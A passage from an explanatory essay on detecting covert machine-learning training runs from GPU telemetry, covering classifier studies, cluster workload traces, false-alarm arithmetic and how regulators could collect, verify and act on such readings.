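- **Long jobs are unusual.** On PAI, 90 percent of instances finished within 4.5 hours, so a classifier might treat longer ones as major training runs. More than half of ASI's jobs would pass that mark.
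- **Jobs on several GPUs are training.** At least half of ASI's generative jobs request four or more GPUs, and many of them are inference.
- **Demanding jobs name a GPU model.** Nearly every ASI job names one, so this no longer separates anything. The name of the chip is informative, but PAI has none of ASI's newer chips to learn from.
- **Light inference requests part of a GPU.** Few ASI tasks do this, so the rule would miss most light inference.
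- **Certain users or group tags mean training.** The hashed values from PAI would mean nothing in ASI.

A classifier could instead rank a job's duration within its cluster, such as by checking whether it ran longer than 90 percent of the other jobs. This would correct for a general rise in durations, but it wouldn't separate training from online inference in ASI, where the two run for similar times.

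Large changes can also happen within a single trace. Around day 120 of the six-month ASI trace, demand for the XPU-A chip rose sharply after Alibaba released software that made models run better on it. A researcher could train a classifier on the first four months and test it on the last two to see how it handles later jobs and a newly popular chip at the same time.

Results from one company may not apply to another, even in the same period. In *On the diversity of cluster workloads and its impact on research results*, Amvrosiadis, Park and colleagues (2018) compared a Google trace used in more than 450 publications with traces from two private data-analysis clusters and two scientific clusters. The private clusters were more like the scientific ones, though they should have resembled Google's. Amvrosiadis and colleagues concluded that researchers had been fitting their methods too closely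 to Google's data.

### Nine counters on nine GPU models

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, includes the broadest test so far of whether a classifier that detects training works on new hardware. They ran 162 programs a total of 1,404 times on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. The programs trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, ran already trained models, or did other work such as scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

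The data came from nine NVML counters, read once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Each 30-second window was summarized with 166 features, including averages, variability and signs of a repeating cycle. A random forest then classified each window as training or not.

The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, with 97.4 percent precision and 98.9 percent recall. Training made up 62 percent of the runs, so always answering "training" would be right about 62 percent of the time.

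Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from a run in the same set, but runs of the same program could be in both the training and test sets. Programs had almost nine runs each on average, so most of the test programs had probably also been in the training set. In a separate test, they held out each ordinary program in turn, and average accuracy was still 97.6 percent. The overlap in programs therefore seems to account for little of the main result.

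The hardware tests show how much the choice of training data matters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPU models | The ninth | 99.8–100% |
| One data-centre GPU model | Another data-centre model | Above 90% |
| One consumer GPU model | A data-centre model | Often below 50% |

The B200 has the lowest result in the first row, which the paper gives as 99.8 percent in one place and 99.4 percent in another. The poor results in the last row probably come from rules based on absolute levels of power and memory use. A laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory can't run the models that a B200 can, and it draws much less power, so a threshold in watts or gigabytes learned on one would be badly wrong on the other. In one version of the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari removed such levels from the step that separates training from inference, leaving mainly the shape and rhythm of the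 readings.

They consider the weak transfer from a single GPU model irrelevant to regulation, because a regulator could collect data from many GPU models. That is reasonable for NVIDIA chips, which all provide the same counters, but less so for a cluster like ASI, where most chips come from other vendors.

The near-perfect results on an unseen GPU also leave open how well the classifier handles new programs, because the eight other GPU models had apparently run many of the same ones. Accuracy could be lower when both the program and the GPU are new.

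### Supply current on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp held out models instead of hardware. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current supplied to one H200, 680 from 17 language models and 250 from 25 non-AI programs. The language models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and each did inference and three kinds of training. Gargiulo and Kulp kept all recordings of each model in the same set.

The classifier was 97 percent accurate over the three classes, while always answering "training" would have been 55 percent accurate. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.955. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight. A low F1 on the 170 inference recordings would therefore reduce the average as much as an equally low F1 on the 510 training recordings.

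Each model used the same batch size and text length for training and inference, so the classifier couldn't tell the two apart by input size. Inference only involved processing prompts, not the memory-limited step of generating replies, so the results may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

Each program also ran in a continuous loop, and every training recording included at least one complete parameter update, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the most recognizable part of training. Large models may update too rarely for every recording to include one. If an iteration took nine seconds, as it might for a 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 A100s, a five-second recording started at a random time would miss the complete update more than 40 percent of the time.

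Transfer to other GPUs remains untested, even to another H200. Kimpson repeated the design with 300 new recordings and got a macro-F1 of 0.933. This supports the method, but the GPU was the same type and came from the same hosting company. Kimpson's main experiments included generating replies, although with a model of only 168 million parameters. They also used different days for fitting the detector, setting its threshold and testing it, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing the conditions of one day.

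Both Rahman and Tajdari and Gargiulo and Kulp detected some deliberately disguised training less reliably.

### Chosen programs and production jobs

The researchers in both studies chose the programs, so the labels are reliable, but the mix of work is much less realistic than in a production trace. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many simultaneous users, data-processing pipelines or predictive analytics. Online inference alone makes up more than half of ASI's workload.

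Production jobs also load data, wait for CPUs, crash, and sit idle while someone fixes the code. A training job in one of these states may show no sign of training for several minutes. Such jobs are common in the Philly and PAI traces but rare in a set of programs that researchers have already debugged.

A test also needs non-training work that resembles training. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 non-training configurations did for each byte they moved. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training, so a classifier that used only this ratio would have raised many false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' test of classifiers that use power readings included five non-training loads that resembled training, and all five scored as training. A classifier's accuracy at telling training from idle GPUs and cryptocurrency mining gives little idea of how it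 would handle such loads.

None of the six main traces supports a full test of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. ASI has both kinds of work, but it lacks power, temperature and PCIe traffic, and a 30-second window would contain only one or two of its readings. MIT Supercloud has five of the nine counters at a high sampling rate, so a researcher could retrain the classifier on those five and run it on MIT's labelled jobs. Those jobs ran on V100s, which are older than any GPU in the study, so this would test new hardware, a new cluster and an earlier period at once. The test would measure only recall, because all the labelled jobs are training.

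A cluster operator could run a better test by recording the nine counters for a random sample of its own jobs and labeling each job by inspecting its code. The sample should include enough of the largest jobs to measure recall by GPU time as well as by number of jobs. If the operator adjusted the classifier after seeing the results, it would need a new sample to test the adjusted version.

Testing has to continue after a classifier is in use, because a lack of alarms may mean only that it has stopped working. Kimpson demonstrated this with a detector that had not learned what an idle GPU looked like. The data used to set its threshold included idle periods, which pushed the threshold far too high. The detector raised no alarms on permitted work, but it flagged only 0.17 percent of the windows from known training jobs, while a correctly fitted version flagged 100 percent. An operator could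 catch such a failure by occasionally running a known training job, especially after installing new hardware or software.

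## Using a classifier to enforce a rule on training

To enforce a rule on training, a government needs an accurate classifier, but it must also decide who collects the readings, which customers to check, and how much evidence to require before it intervenes.

### Proposals for checking how GPUs are used

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which already meter their customers' hardware, do much of this work. They compare the role to that of banks, which verify customers' identities and look into suspicious transactions. They divide AI jobs into four stages of a model's life: design (trying out models and data), training (meaning pre-training), enhancement (which includes fine-tuning), and deployment. ASI's labels combine pre-training and fine-tuning, so a cloud company could not use a classifier trained on them to distinguish the two.

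Their example of a process for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, goes roughly like this:

1. The cloud company lists the hardware configurations it rents out that could train such a model efficiently.
2. It runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and records the telemetry.
3. It uses the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier.
4. It verifies the identity of every customer who uses one of these configurations and asks what they intend to run.
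5. It compares the answers with the classifier's results and investigates further, especially where the classification is uncertain.

Heim and colleagues expect large-scale training to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant speed, with little internet traffic. Internet traffic could help distinguish training from serving, since a service has to exchange data with its users. It would be less useful for distinguishing training from batch inference, which can also run for days without outside contact.

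*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method that needs no classifier. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether repeating part of the recorded training reproduces their snapshots. If 1 percent of a company's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The method also requires governments to track chip sales, and many chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

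*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers agreements between rival states. An inspector would have to check that declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work on known or hidden clusters. The paper identifies six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Much of the technology still needs development or testing against determined opponents.

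Their scheme uses classification more narrowly. If a rule covers only model development, cloud companies could use classifiers to determine how much computation went to development, and inspectors could check only that part in detail.

### What the law has required

From October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP to the federal government. It also required companies to report any cluster with fast enough networking and a peak speed above $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the threshold for training runs in about 12 days.

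The order did not specify how officials would verify developers' reports. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that came closer to requiring classification. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required cloud companies to determine whether foreign customers' training runs had particular technical properties, and to report large runs. The EU's AI Act puts the duty to notify on the developer.

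*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in 2026, uses the rescinded order as its example of a reporting rule and cites no law that requires classification from telemetry. The lack of a citation is weak evidence that no such law exists, so anyone planning for compliance would need to check current statutes and pending bills.

### How many alarms would be right

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent on recordings they made for the purpose. The table applies those rates to a million cases at different base rates.

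| Share of cases that are the kind sought | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 192,855 | 24,633 | 89% |
| 1% | 9,890 | 30,294 | 25% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |

The first row uses training's share of the workload in ASI. Li and colleagues call their figures a "job type distribution" but don't say whether the figures count jobs or GPU time. Other figures in the paper suggest GPU time. High-priority jobs held 68 percent of the cluster's GPU capacity and all jobs together held 93 percent, so high-priority jobs accounted for 73 percent of the capacity in use. Multiplying each job type's share by the portion that ran at high priority and adding the results gives 76 percent, which is close. If the shares count GPU time, they apply to a classifier that judges short windows of readings from each GPU, and 89 percent of the windows it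 flagged would be training. The figure for whole jobs could be very different.

The last row is a better guide to searching for something rare, but even 0.3 percent is too optimistic if the target is a very large training run, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is designed to detect training of any size. On a cluster where 19.5 percent of jobs were training and one job in 10,000 was a run above the legal threshold, the classifier would also flag the ordinary training jobs. Only about 0.05 percent of its alarms would be for runs above the threshold.

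The error rates may differ on a commercial cluster, where much of the work is serving many users at once. If the false-positive rate on ASI's mix of work were 10 percent, the share of alarms in the first row that are correct would fall from 89 to 71 percent. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer.

Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. The law would therefore need to specify who sets the threshold. For half the alarms in the last row to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, and adjusting the threshold alone is unlikely to achieve that.

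### Filtering by GPU-hours and combining readings

A regulator can remove most false alarms by excluding small jobs before using the classifier, because those jobs can't perform enough computation to matter. Suppose only 1,000 of the million jobs used enough GPU-hours to be relevant, including all 100 large training runs, and the other 900 were not training. The classifier would flag about 99 of the runs and 28 other jobs, so 78 percent of the alarms would be correct. Most of the improvement comes from the filter, which raises the base rate from 0.01 percent to 10 percent.

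At the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 28 million GPU-hours, or 14 million if 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. The largest generative-AI job in ASI used just over 800,000 GPU-hours. A regulator could set the filter well below 14 million to allow for runs split into several jobs and still exclude nearly every job on an ordinary cluster.

Combining readings also helps, but the rule for combining them matters. A one-hour job has 120 windows of 30 seconds. If errors occurred independently in 3.06 percent of windows, and one flagged window were enough for an alarm, 98 percent of one-hour non-training jobs would set off an alarm. Requiring three flagged windows out of five would reduce the chance of a false alarm in a given group of five to about 0.03 percent. Even then, a service that ran for nine days would have almost 26,000 windows and would probably set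 off a few alarms.

For a long job, the share of all its windows that the classifier flags is a better measure. If errors were independent, that share would be about 3 percent for a service and 99 percent for a training job, so a cutoff of one half would misclassify almost no jobs.

Errors are unlikely to be independent across windows of the same job, because a service that resembles training in one window will often resemble it in the next. At the extreme, a 3 percent error rate could mean that 3 percent of services look like training all the time, and averaging more readings would not correct those errors. A regulator therefore needs error rates for whole jobs, measured on the kinds of work that pass the GPU-hours filter.

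### Choosing what to judge

Windows are convenient to classify but a poor basis for a legal decision, because half a minute of training does not break a rule on large models. A job is closer to what the rule covers, but one training run may consist of many jobs. For a rule on total computation, it makes more sense to classify the windows and add up each customer's GPU-hours of training.

Suppose a customer used 30 million H100-hours in a year, enough to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP at full speed. If the classifier labelled 20 percent of that time as training, the training could have used at most $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, ignoring any training windows the classifier missed. If the customer had done no training at all, a 3.06 percent false-positive rate would make it appear to have done at most $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 3 percent of the threshold. Scattered errors would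 therefore rarely lead to a wrong accusation, but a very large batch-inference job could if the classifier consistently mistook it for training.

Customers can also divide their work among cloud companies. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold slightly above the compute of current models would make this difficult. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer might need more than ten suppliers to stay below the threshold with each. They also recommend recording how fast a customer can compute, not only the total, because a customer who trains briefly at each of several companies may have a small total at each but an unusually large cluster.

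### Choosing what to collect

Heim and colleagues group the possible evidence by how much access it requires.

| Data | Do cloud companies collect it? | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes | Who is responsible |
| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes | Maximum computation, likely type of work |
| Power and traffic between servers | Yes | Type and amount of work |
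| Activity and memory traffic of each GPU | Some do | Type and amount of work |
| Code, data and settings | No | Details such as the training data |

Hardware and hours are the best starting point, because cloud companies need them for billing and customers can hardly falsify them. Customers can alter the patterns in power, traffic and GPU activity by changing their programs, although this usually makes the programs somewhat less efficient.

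A rule could require billing records for all customers and detailed telemetry only for those whose GPU-hours pass the filter. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need nine counters from each GPU every second. The rule should specify the counters, because a requirement to report "utilization" would let companies submit figures that measure different things.

### Keeping the records and hearing appeals

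Nine four-byte readings a second add up to about 3 megabytes per GPU per day. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce less than 3 terabytes in 90 days, so privacy is a better reason than storage costs to delete telemetry early. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators keep sensitive training data and users' prompts for perhaps a few days when checks find no discrepancies. Operators need to keep billing totals much longer, because the computation behind one model can build up over many months. Telemetry falls between the two, and a sensible rule might require operators to keep it until the regulator has checked the period it covers.

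Heim and colleagues would let the cloud company hold the detailed records. Regulators could request summaries, and would get the details only for enforcement or legal proceedings. This limits what any one government learns about developers, which matters when customers and data centres are in different countries. European courts have struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. But the proposal works poorly when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, since both may profit from hiding a run. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for those cases.

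A customer who disputes an alarm needs to know which jobs caused it and needs a way to offer other evidence, such as logs or a demonstration of the program. The telemetry that caused the alarm would probably not be enough to clear them. Whoever reviews the dispute should be independent of the company that ran the classifier.

Baker and colleagues describe escalating steps an inspector could take when evidence is unclear: ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site or activity, use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off some of its clusters. A wrongly accused customer would lose 240,000 GPU-hours if 10,000 GPUs were switched off for one day, so an inspector should respond to a classifier's alarm with questions before demanding a shutdown. Baker and colleagues also recommend caution with technology that can both detect a violation and block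 the hardware, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Is coarse telemetry enough?

Coarse telemetry can give a regulator the information it needs without exposing the customer's work. Reading Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters gives no access to a model's parameters, training data or code. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable for routine checks. A developer may also be more willing to accept a rule that does not require it to disclose trade secrets.

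Telemetry still reveals something about a model, as the classifiers trained on MIT's data showed. A competitor could also use frequent readings to learn when a company started a large run and how often the run failed. Coarser data reduces these risks.

Coarse data can hide the patterns that distinguish training from other jobs, making the results useless. A regulator who collects too little data may wrongly accuse more customers and then need to see their code to clear them, which would be worse for privacy than collecting more detailed telemetry at the start.

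The better compromise is to collect more detail on fewer customers. Billing records alone could rule out most customers. One-second telemetry would cover the few who remain. A request for code or training records would need specific grounds for suspicion.

### Making the readings trustworthy

A regulator can rely on a classifier only if it can trust the party that supplies the readings. When a customer rents GPUs, the cloud company controls the underlying system and can read the counters itself. But a company that owns its data centre controls all the software and could send the regulator false values. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures apply only if the readings have not been falsified in this way.

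They list what a regulator would need from the hardware to justify that assumption. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign each reading with a secret key, in a way that prevents the operator from resending old readings. And the chip must verify the monitoring program when it starts, so that nobody can replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

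Some chips already have related security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around current versions. An inspector could instead attach separate sensors to the power supply. These don't depend on the operator's software, but the inspector has to protect them from tampering and check for power cables or generators that bypass them.

### Computation and purpose

Even perfect telemetry readings show only what kind of computation took place. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The US order had separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A classifier using telemetry could help find a large training run, but it would have little basis for determining whether the training data consisted of protein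 sequences or novels.

Telemetry also can't show whether a model will act as an autonomous agent, carrying out tasks with little supervision. The same model can answer questions in one product and operate a computer in another, depending largely on the tools, permissions and instructions a developer gives it. The GPUs perform the same kind of forward passes in both cases. Heim and colleagues suggest that rules on deployment could consider a system's access to the outside world and its ability to act without direct supervision. A regulator would have to learn about both from the developer or by testing the system.

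Confidential computing may allow closer inspection without exposing trade secrets. The developer and the inspector each supply encrypted data to a program that both have examined, and the chip releases only an agreed result, such as whether the model passed a test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software. But a verifiable rule may still miss its purpose. Baker and colleagues note, for example, that a limit on training FLOP does not fully capture the aim of preventing harmful capabilities.

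### Checking a declared workload

A regulator could ask an operator what its GPUs are running and investigate any readings that don't fit the answer.

Kimpson's detector learned only from the current a GPU drew during permitted work. It checked five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows differed from what it had learned. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had inserted into work declared as inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

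The method avoids having to transfer a classifier to new hardware, because the inspector makes the recordings on the operator's own GPUs. But the result depends on what those recordings include. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the detector signalled an alarm during 99.97 percent of the idle time in the test. An inspector would quickly notice that failure. But if an operator secretly ran training during the recording session, the detector could learn to accept it, and the inspector would see no sign of a problem.

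This approach suits a data centre that runs a few stable services. It would be much harder to use on a public cloud, where thousands of customers change their programs without notice.

Baker and colleagues describe another check, in which the operator stores a record of its work and the inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. An exact repeat of inference takes some preparation, because language models often choose words at random and rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. The operator can record the random choices, keep the same batches of requests and use integer arithmetic, which adds numbers without these rounding errors.

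The inspector also has to check that the declared work accounts for all the computation the GPUs could have done. Suppose a cluster would perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in a month at 50 percent of its peak speed, and the operator declares $8 \times 10^{24}$. The missing fifth could be hidden work, or the operator may have run its GPUs at 40 percent of peak. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the expected efficiency, which would make the remaining gaps more informative.
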